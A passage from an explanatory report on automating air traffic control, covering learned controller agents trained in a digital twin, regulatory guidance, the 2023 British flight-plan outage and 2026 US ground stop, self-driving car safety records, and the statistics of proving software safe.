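| One aircraft is 10 miles off its route | 0.94 |
| The aircraft are 60 miles apart and will pass 10 miles apart | 0.02 |
| The aircraft are 60 miles apart and will pass 5 miles apart | 0.44 |
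| The aircraft are 60 miles apart and will collide | 1.20 |
| The aircraft are 4 miles apart and moving away from each other | 1.03 |

Each instruction also adds a penalty of up to 0.3 per step, which fades over a minute. At the end, the agent earns bonuses for bringing the aircraft out at the right place, keeping them inside the sector and giving each one fewer than 30 instructions.

The agent starts losing points long before the aircraft are close, which teaches it to act early. Some earlier learned controllers were penalized only after aircraft had lost separation. The score penalizes a loss of separation but doesn't forbid it, whereas an engineer writing rules could ban it outright. The penalty per step is about the same as for letting one aircraft stray 10 miles off its route, a balance the designers found by trying different settings.

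Training took about 60 hours of computing and gave the agent roughly six years of simulated flying. In 100 test runs it lost separation once. A second agent, which could choose any turn of up to 90 degrees in steps of 10, had the same amount of training and lost separation nine times. Fewer choices seem to have made the task easier to learn, but the comparison includes only one agent of each kind, and repeated training can produce quite different agents.

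Even the better agent is far from ready for a live sector. One loss in 100 half-hours is about one every two days of continuous work, with only two aircraft to look after. The agent also gave an average of 81 instructions per run, or one every 22 seconds, which is more than the limit its training rewarded. When the aircraft only had to follow their routes, an agent built in the same way needed about seven. The six years of practice, more than any trainee gets, were all with the same kind of encounter.

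Other researchers have simplified the traffic in different ways. Carvell and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Brittain and Wei in which the aircraft flew at one height along fixed routes and had to stay only 3 miles apart, and the agents could change only their speeds. In a 2023 study by Sui and others, the agent could turn aircraft and change their height, but it only had to separate one pair. It is hard to tell which method is best from results on such different tasks, which is a good argument for a common exam.

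### A shadow trial planned for 2026

Karp and Iannotta, writing in the magazine Aerospace America before Easter 2025, described a shadow trial that Bluebird planned for 2026. An agent would receive live traffic data and send its instructions to simulated copies of the aircraft in the twin. The researchers would compare its performance with that of the controllers at Swanwick. Data would flow only out of the operations room, so the agent's instructions could not reach a real aircraft.

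In an earlier trial using recorded traffic above London, an agent controlled aircraft between 20,000 and 30,000 feet while human controllers handled those above. The Turing Institute called the results "promising". The controllers' comments helped correct the digital twin, for instance where a sector had the wrong shape or aircraft entered it in unrealistic places.

The live trial may be running late. In early 2026, Keane, Pepper and colleagues wrote in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* that the live data connection was still in development. NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace*, published in March 2026, did not mention the trial. By early December no result had been published, and it was unclear whether the trial had begun.

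NATS has already used the twin to assess applicants for trainee controller posts, in autumn 2025 (NATS, 2026). The team has also released a free version and, in Project Bluebird's *BluebirdATC*, invites outside developers to enter a competition to build agents for it.

A shadow trial would test an agent on unscripted traffic, which the exam can't do. But once the agent and the human controller give different instructions, the simulated aircraft and the real one fly different paths, and the outcome of the agent's instruction depends on the simulator. The twin's data sources also leave out what pilots say on the radio, so if a pilot asked to turn back with a sick passenger, only the controller would hear the request. And because accidents ought to be years apart, a few weeks without a mistake would prove little about the risk of one.

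### What regulators ask of learned software

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems into three levels. At Level 1 they assist people, at Level 2 they work in a team with people, and at Level 3 they act with partial supervision or none. Keane and colleagues place the twin at Level 1, because it forecasts the effect of an instruction but does not decide whether to issue it. They place Bluebird's agents between Levels 2 and 3, because the agents choose and carry out instructions while a person can override them.

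EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only Levels 1 and 2, which exclude the most automated systems. Its objectives are still drafts and vary with the level and with who will use the software. Developers have to document their work so that others can trace it, and show by testing that the software does what they intended. The guidance also covers safety, security, ethics and whether users can understand the software's decisions.

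Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which regulates NATS, has published general principles for AI, and Keane and colleagues expect the CAA's detailed guidance to resemble EASA's. According to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin*, no detailed standards for machine learning in air traffic management had been published by the start of 2026.

The CAA also recommends that developers write an assurance case, an argument that breaks one large claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Keane and colleagues are writing one whose main claim is that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses. One of the smaller claims is that simulated Boeing 737-800 descents vary as much as real ones, and the comparison of descent times is part of the evidence. The team does not yet say it has proved the main claim, and for many measures nobody has set how accurate the twin must be.

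An assurance case would be harder to write for a learned agent than for Hawk, whose rules an inspector can read one by one. The reinforcement-learning agent's behaviour depends on about 5,000 numbers in a neural network, and an inspector could not explain a decision by looking at any one of them.

Explanations may not be enough to earn controllers' trust. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to watch two types of agent in simulated exercises. Showing how the agents made decisions helped somewhat, and the researchers call it an essential foundation for trust. But the controllers also needed to understand the agent during live work and to judge its actions professionally competent.

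Regulators have not yet decided whether to approve an agent separately from the digital twin used to train it. Separate approval would be simpler, but an agent may have learned to rely on the twin's errors, and checking either one alone could miss that.

The Turing Institute told Karp and Iannotta that a fully autonomous agent would rightly take a very long time to regulate, so the team plans to turn to more realistic uses in the short to medium term. Marc Thomas, who leads NATS's work on the twin, suggests decision support for controllers. He still wants the research to aim for higher levels of automation, because he doubts that regulators will otherwise write rules for them.

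## When the computers stop: Britain in August 2023 and the United States in November 2026

Conflict probes, ARGOS and Bluebird's agents all depend on other computers for flight plans and radar positions, and those computers can also encounter situations nobody has tested. On 28 August 2023, one flight plan stopped the British system that prepares flight plans for controllers. On 13 November 2026, a flood of data disrupted radar and radio at most American en route centres, and the FAA halted departures nationwide for nearly five hours.

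Neither failure caused an accident or involved software that separates aircraft. But full automation would need the same data, and both times people kept flights safe by handling much less traffic.

### One flight plan from Los Angeles

The route in an airline's flight plan is a series of waypoints, which are named points on the map. For flights in Europe, Eurocontrol adds more waypoints, converts the plan to a standard format and sends it to the countries that need it. In Britain, a program called FPRSA-R then works out which part of the route lies in British airspace and passes that part to the controllers' main computer. The program had processed more than 15 million plans since September 2018 without causing a delay, according to NATS.

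At 8:32 on a busy bank holiday Monday, it received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The plan complied fully with international rules. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces what happened next:

1. The software found the waypoint where the flight would enter British airspace, APSOV.
2. It looked for the exit point and found SITET. Eurocontrol had added SITET, and the software accepted only waypoints that were also in the airline's original plan, so it rejected this one.
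3. It tried the next candidate, ETRAT, and rejected it for the same reason.
4. It tried DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan did contain DVL, so the software accepted it. But in that plan DVL meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which has the same code.
5. The flight now appeared to leave British airspace long before entering it. The software treated the data as corrupt and shut itself down, as its designers intended, to keep false information from controllers.

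The backup machine took over at once and received the same plan. Because it ran the same software, it made the same search and shut down too. Both machines had stopped within about 20 seconds.

The main and backup machines had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms, which would have helped in a fire or a power cut. NATS and the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, told the review that the backup was mainly for hardware faults. It offered no protection against a mistake in the code, so multiplying the two machines' failure rates would have greatly understated the risk of losing both.

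The FAA had a similar problem in January 2023, when it halted departures nationwide for about 90 minutes because the system that sends notices to pilots failed. O'Connor reports in *NOTAM System Outage Halts U.S. Flights* that FAA staff had found one corrupted file in both the main system and the backup.

### Could testing have found the fault?

More than 3,000 waypoints around the world share a code with another, so a duplicate alone would not have stopped the software. The route had to include two waypoints with the same code, one before Britain and one after it. The second had to be close to the exit point, and the airline's plan had to omit both. The same flight had operated on earlier days, but its track varied and had never produced this combination.

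NATS and Frequentis Comsoft say that testing could not reasonably have found the fault. That is probably true of tests on ordinary traffic, because if one flight plan in 15 million causes the failure, a test with a million recorded plans has about a 6% chance of including such a plan.

But NATS's design document required the software to handle duplicate codes, and Frequentis Comsoft has acknowledged that its programmers left out that logic after the coding proved more complex than they expected. A test based on the requirement, using a route with the same code before and after Britain, could have exposed the gap. The review panel wrote that it would have expected such a check, and recommended that NATS review how it assures its software. The fault was therefore only partly a long-tail problem, because NATS had anticipated this rare situation.

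One flight's plan stopped the processing of every other plan, although nothing was wrong with the flight itself. When an engine fails, by contrast, one flight is in trouble and controllers make room for it. A person checking the plan by hand would probably have noticed that a flight to Paris could not leave British airspace over North Dakota, and would have moved on to the next plan.

NATS defends the decision to stop on the grounds that the software could not tell whether one plan was bad or many were, and that stopping set off an alarm so engineers could investigate. Frequentis Comsoft added that the system must never lose a plan, because later messages may amend it. These are good reasons not to delete a plan, but they don't rule out setting one aside, alerting staff and stopping only if several more fail. The company agreed, with hindsight, that once a plan had stopped the first machine,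 the design should have kept that plan from reaching the second.

### Six hours without automatic processing

| Time (28 August 2023) | Event | Flights allowed per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both machines shut down | No limit |
| 11:00 | First limit takes effect | 360 |
| 12:30 | Second limit takes effect | 60 |
| 12:39 | NATS contacts the manufacturer | 60 |
| 12:58 | Engineers start to isolate the plan | 60 |
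| 13:00 | Third limit takes effect | 30 |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes | 30 |
| 15:24 | NATS begins to ease the limits | Rising |
| 18:03 | The last limit ends | No limit |

Controllers still had flight data after 8:32, because their main computer always stores the next four hours of it. But the stored data slowly went out of date as flights changed route, height or departure time. Staff could type in corrections and new plans at seven terminals, but they could enter only about 60 plans an hour, compared with the 700 to 800 that the software handled in a typical busy hour.

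They gave priority to aircraft already in the air, because controllers needed accurate data on those first. Departure limits could not help with these flights, or with flights from outside Europe and its neighbours, which the limits did not cover. The first limit allowed about 75% of the expected traffic and the last only about 6%. NATS reported no safety incidents, and about 75% of the day's planned flights operated.

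Restarting the software did not help, because the system that delivers messages to it kept each plan at the front of a queue until it received confirmation that the plan had gone through. No confirmation came for this plan, so after every restart the software received it again and stopped. NATS's engineers did not realise that the plan was still in the queue. The engineer qualified to do a full restart was on call at home and took an hour and a half to reach the site, and NATS's specialist in the software had never seen the fault message. The manufacturer understood how the two systems worked together, and 19 minutes after NATS contacted it, it told staff to isolate the plan.

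Full automation would make such delays more serious, because no controllers would be working normally while engineers looked for the fault. It would also need more engineers on site. NATS calculated that keeping second-level engineers at both its centres around the clock would take 102 more staff and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. The review recommended matching engineering cover to traffic levels.

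The failure affected more than 700,000 people. According to Aviation News' *UK CAA publishes 2023 NATS failure interim report*, about 300,000 passengers had their flights cancelled, 95,000 were delayed by more than three hours, and another 300,000 had shorter delays. The review put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million, most of which fell on airlines.

The panel also asked whether more typists could have kept the traffic moving. NATS estimated that about 200 extra staff could replace 80% of the software's capacity in the busiest seven months of the year, for £10.75 million a year. On cost alone, hiring them might pay for itself if it prevented one such failure every seven to nine years. But NATS expected that so many people typing quickly would make dangerous errors, and the panel agreed that the plan was not justified.

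### A router in Arkansas

The FAA halted departures at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November 2026 and let them resume at 8:15. According to the agency's first detailed account, carried in Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), about 1,000 connection attempts were hitting the telecommunications network every four to five seconds, disrupting radar and radio at 17 of the FAA's 22 en route centres. The instability spread to several approach control facilities.

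The excess traffic came from a radar station in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio station in El Dorado, Arkansas. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, had been installing a router at El Dorado. The network stabilized once the company blocked both sites. The FAA found no sign of a cyberattack.

Explanations of the cause have changed since the day of the outage. Sources first told reporters that a network update had led to a reboot, a crash and an outage, according to CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026). The next day, Duffy blamed a faulty router during routine maintenance (Boggs, 2026, *What caused the FAA ground stop?*). On 30 November, L3Harris instead blamed an incompatibility between two types of router that flooded the network with messages. Inquisitr's *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground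 stop* (2026), which summarises agency reports, adds that L3Harris thought a recent change from copper to fibre-optic cable had made the problem worse.

Bedford gave Congress the fullest account on 1 December, according to the Altoona Mirror's *FAA leader explains air disruption to Congress* (2026). Technicians had tried to install the router on 21 October but failed. On 13 November a technician had trouble configuring it because of an undiscovered fault in the main fibre line, and "ultimately forced it through". This flooded a backup copper line with messages, and the flood spread across the network. On 2 December Duffy told the Senate that L3Harris had configured the router wrongly and that monitoring of the network was inadequate. ABC News reported that he also admitted the FAA should have supervised the contractor better.

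The companies dispute parts of this. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made the router, believes the device worked as the installer had configured it. L3Harris denies Duffy's claim that it failed to hand over test logs. The Department of Transportation has asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris, so the division of blame may change again. But in each account, work on one router at a remote site triggered the failure.

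Officials also told reporters that L3Harris had installed the same type of router at least 68 times without trouble. Even if that is true, 68 successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as about one in 23. Another router, installed in Texas a few weeks earlier, had also malfunctioned. A bigger problem is that one bad installation could disrupt 17 centres, so the network needed to contain a fault at the site where it began. The FAA has since switched off the routers' broadcast function at the site where the trouble started and on about 60 similar routers. It has also halted the installation of new ones, according to Richardson (2026), *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure*.

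The FAA blames its old network for the instability and points out that none of its newly upgraded towers went down. But the trouble started when a technician connected new equipment to the old network, so some of the risk also comes from the transition between old and new equipment. If the FAA automated control of the traffic, that transition would take years.

The FAA had extended SMART to every en route centre three days before the ground stop, but says the outage was unrelated to the tool. Bedford, Duffy and L3Harris have since given explanations that all concern routers and the network.

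About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the ground stop began, and all of them landed safely. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working, so controllers could still talk to aircraft and track them. Medical, police and military flights continued. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,500 flights that day, though not all because of the ground stop, and about 18,000 over four days.

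### Controlling traffic with fewer tools

After a failure, the amount of traffic that controllers can handle depends on what they have lost. In Britain they still had radar and radio, but the information about each aircraft's planned route was becoming unreliable. Controllers can then ask pilots for their route and height, and telephone the next centre with details that software would normally pass on. This takes longer for each aircraft, so they can handle fewer.

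Without radar, controllers use an older method called procedural control. Pilots report by radio when they pass a waypoint and when they expect to reach the next, and the controller writes the times and heights on paper strips. The minimum vertical separation can stay at 1,000 feet, because pilots can read out their height. But aircraft following one another at the same height must commonly be ten minutes' flying time apart. At 480 knots that is 80 nautical miles, instead of 5 with radar, so a route at one height can take only one-sixteenth as many aircraft.

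If a radio frequency fails, a controller can try a spare one or the international emergency frequency, or ask another aircraft or a neighbouring centre to pass on a message. Pilots who still hear nothing have standard rules for continuing their flight, so controllers can predict roughly where they will go.

These methods work when the controller already has a mental picture of the traffic and doesn't have too many aircraft to handle. Today's sectors usually don't have too many, because managers limit the traffic to what a person can handle with working equipment. In an automated sector, the controller might lack that picture and have too many aircraft.

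### Thirty aircraft and a controller who can handle fifteen

Suppose that automation lets a sector hold 30 aircraft, but a controller who takes over can handle only 15. If the automation fails when the sector is full, the controller immediately has twice as many aircraft as they can handle. Even 15 may be too many, since controllers who mostly supervise lose practice.

How long the shortage lasts depends on how quickly aircraft leave. If each takes 12 minutes to cross the sector, 30 aircraft leave at a rate of 2.5 a minute. If no more arrive, the sector is down to 15 after six minutes. For N aircraft, the time is

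minutes until 15 remain = 12 × (1 − 15/N).

This assumes that the neighbouring sectors still work and can stop sending aircraft. If they have failed too, as most American en route centres did at the same time in November, each aircraft that leaves one overloaded sector enters another. The total number of aircraft then falls only as flights land. If every flight lasts two hours and none takes off after the failure, the same formula applies with 120 minutes in place of 12.

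| Aircraft in each sector when the automation stops | Time until 15 remain, one sector fails | Time until 15 remain, all sectors fail |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | None | None |
| 20 | 3 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 30 | 6 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 45 | 8 minutes | 80 minutes |

The figures are invented, but the last two columns differ so much that they would still differ with other reasonable figures. Diverting flights to nearer airports would shorten the longer times. On 11 September 2001, controllers with working equipment needed 151 minutes to land 4,500 aircraft.

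### How supporters of automation can reply

Designers could make the fallback another program instead of a person, as Erzberger did with TSAFE, and they could build it to handle 30 aircraft. But the British failure shows that the second program must have different code from the first, and the November failure shows that it must not depend on the same network for its radar data.

NATS told the review that the main reason not to use different code more widely is the cost of developing it, integrating it and proving it safe. NATS uses it in the most critical systems, such as radio and radar, but neither NATS nor Frequentis Comsoft could name any air traffic control provider that uses it to process flight plans. A failure in flight plan processing mostly causes delay, whereas software that separates aircraft would be at least as critical as radar, so the case for paying for different code would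 be much stronger. Even then, two teams working from the same specification could both repeat its mistakes, though they would be unlikely to leave out the same line of code.

Regulators could instead limit the traffic. If an automated sector never holds more than 15 aircraft, a controller can take over all of them when the software stops. The limit has to apply to each available controller, because somebody supervising two sectors with 15 aircraft each would suddenly have 30. It would therefore remove most of the extra capacity and much of the saving in staff that automation offers, but leave better routes, fewer mistakes and less tired controllers. A limit of 20 would be a compromise, if regulators accepted three difficult minutes after a local failure and a difficult half hour after a national one.

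The software could also arrange the traffic so that flights stay clear of each other for several minutes without further instructions. AERA's planners wanted ten minutes, and Bluebird's Mallard checks for 15. Ten minutes is longer than any time in the middle column of the table, so a controller taking over one failed sector of 30 aircraft would be down to 15 aircraft before the first conflict. But if the neighbouring sectors took five minutes to stop sending aircraft, getting down to 15 would take 11 minutes.

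Keeping those minutes clear takes up airspace. With the forecast errors assumed for conflict probes, two aircraft must be forecast to pass about 9 miles apart to have a 99% chance of staying 5 miles apart ten minutes later. For 20 minutes, they must be forecast to pass nearly 13 miles apart. No forecast of this kind could cover the hour needed after a national failure.

Separating aircraft by height lasts longer than separating them by horizontal distance, because two aircraft cruising 1,000 feet apart in height stay apart for as long as both hold their heights. But a sector covering 29,000 to 41,000 feet has only 13 levels. Thirteen aircraft, about as many as a controller can handle anyway, could each have their own level, while 30 would have to share levels.

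The three replies therefore suit different failures. Clear minutes and moderate limits can cover the loss of one sector. If traffic is well above what people can handle, only a second automated system with its own code and data supply can cover a network-wide failure. Until such a system has passed tests at full traffic, full automation is much easier to justify at today's traffic levels with controllers in the building than at twice those levels without them.

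## What self-driving cars show about rare situations

Full automation has not been put into service in air traffic control, but it has long been used on the roads. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, carries passengers in driverless cars in 15 American cities. The cars drive among pedestrians, fire engines and road works, so they often meet rare situations. General Motors ran a rival service, Cruise, which lost its Californian permits after its software mishandled a collision in 2023.

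### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo's published safety figures compare the number of crashes these cars had with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Most of these figures are rates and percentages, and the counts below are calculated from them.

| Crashes on ordinary streets, to June 2026 | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
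|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| An airbag went off | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% fewer |
| Injury after one vehicle ran into the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48% fewer |

The gap is smallest for rear-end crashes, probably because a careful car can do little about a driver who runs into it from behind.

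Waymo takes the human figures from police reports and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It raises the figure for injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that never reach the police. It also counts its own cars' crashes whoever was to blame. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper, used the same approach at 56.7 million miles. IIHS, the American insurers' road safety institute, also supports the general result in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. The institute points out that the law requires companies to report crashes but not mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but other companies do not, so nobody can work out their crash rates.

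Waymo chose the method, though outsiders can check the results against public crash reports. The human drivers in the comparison include drunk, tired and distracted ones. The figures don't adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. They also leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a comparison and had some of its worst trouble in 2026. The figures include only crashes, so they leave out cases such as a car driving past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

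These weaknesses would have to be very large to reverse the result. Even if human drivers had half as many serious crashes as Waymo estimates, Waymo's cars would still have had only about a tenth as many as human drivers. A study with the insurer Swiss Re compared Waymo with recent models of human-driven cars over 25 million miles, and still found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo.

A system can therefore have many kinds of rare, odd failures and still be safer on average. Many human crashes happen in ordinary situations because the driver is speeding, drunk or looking at a phone, and a computer avoids most of these. By Waymo's figures, its cars could have had 840 more injury crashes from causes that would never trouble a person and still been no more dangerous than the average driver.

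### What went wrong, and what the companies changed

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but hit her too. Cruise's software classified the crash as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over out of the traffic, so the car drove on for about 20 feet with the woman underneath it. She survived with serious injuries. A human driver would probably have realised that someone who had just been in front of the car was now under it.

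Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after more kinds of collision. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented what happened. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. Cruise's cars had driven roughly 5 million miles with one serious injury. By Waymo's benchmark, San Francisco's drivers would have about two over that distance, so the injury does not show that Cruise's cars were worse. The kind of failure and the company's conduct afterwards mattered more than the injury rate.

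On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and to many of the city's traffic lights. Waymo's self-driving software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but in doubtful cases the car sends a question to a remote assistance worker and waits for the answer. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But so many cars sent questions at once that answers came late, and cars stood still in streets that were already jammed. Waymo suspended the service, then updated the whole fleet so that the cars would take account of a wider power cut and cross dark junctions more decisively.

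Waymo's trouble with school buses began with a software update. American drivers must normally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, began investigating after a media report about one Waymo car that didn't stay stopped for a school bus, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

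*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, explains the cause. Waymo had programmed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. After an update dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' movements, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the way and drive on. Police issued 12 citations in seven weeks. Waymo corrected all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November, and no car had hit anyone.

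The correction did not end the problem. Austin's school district counted five incidents after Waymo assured it that updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the correction was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the correction. Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

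At least one of the later incidents involved human error. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers also passed the bus.

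Flooding and road works led to two recalls in 2026. On 20 April an empty Waymo car detected water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it. The same day Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and places with a high risk of floods on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A month later it suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, according to SFist (2026).

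Six times in April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into the road works beyond. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) explains that the software either did not recognise the road works or gave priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo took its cars off freeways, updated the software on all 3,871 cars between 16 and 29 June, and began returning them to freeways on 25 June.

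The cars then entered closed lanes another 11 times between 1 October and 9 November, again without a collision (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Three of them drove into road works on US Route 101 on 5 November (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another used the shoulder to try to overtake police cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic. The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo then stopped driving on freeways everywhere else too (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

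On 20 November Waymo issued one recall over the closed lanes and another over police officers directing traffic by hand, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Cars had stopped for the officers' signals but had not stayed stopped.

| Failure | When a change reached the fleet | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Passing school buses | 17 November 2025 | More incidents; NHTSA inquiry a year later |
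| Driving into floods | 20 April 2026 (limits on where and when) | Service suspended in four cities in May |
| Entering freeway road works | 29 June 2026 | 11 more entries by 9 November; cars now off freeways |
| Not staying stopped for police signals | Before the recall of 20 November 2026 | Too early to tell |

The repeated entries show that a recall and an update to every car can leave a problem unsolved. They do not prove that the June update failed, because nobody can compare the rates without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove before and after it.

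Most of these situations were common. School buses stop on American streets every school day, and road crews close freeway lanes every night. Engineers had written software to handle them. The failures happened when two sensible rules conflicted, or when a response that was right in most cases was wrong in that one. The British flight-planning failure was similar in that NATS had foreseen duplicate codes. Cruise's collision came closest to being an event that nobody had imagined.

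### How the cars operate without a solution for everything

Waymo began with small areas rather than waiting for software that could handle every road. Its cars drive only where it has mapped the streets and regulators have agreed. In November 2025, for example, California's DMV approved a larger area in the north of the state, according to a map published by the state's public utilities commission (CPUC). If the software cannot cope with something, Waymo can shrink the area, as it did for floods and freeways. ARGOS, Maastricht's prototype, would also start small, with the quiet hours of the night.

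Waymo also tests its software in simulation. In one study, its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about human mistakes. But the reconstructions come from records of human driving, so they cannot include a failure that only software would produce, such as driving on because a waiting school bus seems about to move.

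A self-driving car can stop when its software is unsure, which works for many causes of uncertainty but is not always safe. Cruise's car did harm by pulling over after it had already stopped. During the San Francisco power cut, stationary cars blocked the streets, although each was safe on its own.

Remote assistance gives a self-driving car an option between carrying on and stopping. A remote worker answers questions about the scene but does not steer. This lets a few people support many cars, as long as the cars need help at different times. For example, suppose that 1,000 cars share 20 workers, who each take 30 seconds to answer a question. Together the workers can answer 2,400 questions an hour. Normally each car sends one question an hour, so the workers are busy 42% of the time. If the power fails and each car needs an answer after every 15 minutes of driving, the workers can reach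 each car only once every 25 minutes. Each car then drives for 15 minutes and waits for 10, so about 400 cars are standing still at any moment.

The numbers are invented, but they don't exaggerate the mechanism. A fourfold rise in questions is enough to stop two cars in five because the questions all have the same cause and arrive together. The same would happen if a thunderstorm made automated sectors call for human help at the same time. Adding workers would fix the problem, but most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

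### How much driving proves that software is safe?

A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks, and a simple rule gives its strength. If software fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would give so clean a record only 5% of the time:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

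After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied this to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so self-driving cars would need

3 ÷ (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years.

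Waymo's fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to an earlier Waymo update, so it covers 275 million miles in about 16 months. Its total must have passed that distance in July 2026. But RAND's figure applies only if there are no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo car, and one person died. The national rate counts deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one. With one death, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo accepts that it has not yet driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

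Serious crashes are more common, so they give an answer sooner. The table applies the rule to Waymo's serious-injury figures, using 7.8 instead of 3 for the row with three crashes.

| Where | Million miles | Serious or fatal crashes | 95% upper bound, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five areas | 271.3 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
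| Austin | 21.1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo reports a 100% reduction in each of Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, but its cars have driven so little in Atlanta that their true rate there could still be worse than that of human drivers.

Software updates weaken the evidence further. Waymo pools the miles of every version, which is reasonable for measuring its effect on road safety so far. Strictly, though, the count should restart with each new version, and the update of August 2025 introduced a fault that earlier versions had not shown. Waymo replaced that version within 13 weeks. Even at 4 million miles a week, it would have driven at most 52 million miles, enough to show only that its death rate was below about 6 per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times the human rate.

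Air traffic control has to meet a much stricter standard. For new en route systems, ICAO's target is no more than 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours in each dimension, meaning sideways, lengthways and in height. To show that software meets it in one dimension takes

3 ÷ (5 / 1 billion) = 600 million flight hours

without a fatal accident of that kind. If each of the 17 million flights a year in the United States lasts two hours, that is almost 18 years of the whole country's traffic. A sector that always held 15 aircraft would take more than 4,500 years. Allowing 15 accidents per billion hours for the three dimensions together cuts the total to 200 million hours, which is still about six years of national traffic.

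No authority could run that trial before approving the software, because the trial would mean handing the country's traffic over to it. Individual controllers don't pass such a test either. Their training is many thousands of times shorter than the trial would be, and the public trusts them because of the record of the system they join.

### Simulation and near misses

Simulation produces flight hours quickly. Bluebird's digital twin runs a sector at about 50 times real speed, so 1,000 copies with 15 aircraft each would reach 600 million flight hours in 33 days. But the result would apply only to the simulation, which can't produce events its designers left out.

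A better use is to test one kind of situation at a time. The accident rate is the sum, over all kinds of situation, of

how often it arises × the chance that the software fails when it does.

Suppose an emergency arises once in 100,000 flight hours. Real traffic would produce 6,000 examples in 600 million hours, but a simulator can run them in a day. If the software handles all 6,000, its chance of failing is below 1 in 2,000, and this emergency adds fewer than 5 accidents per billion hours. A rate of 5 would use up the whole allowance for one dimension. With 100 such emergencies, each would therefore need about 600,000 runs, which computers can do.

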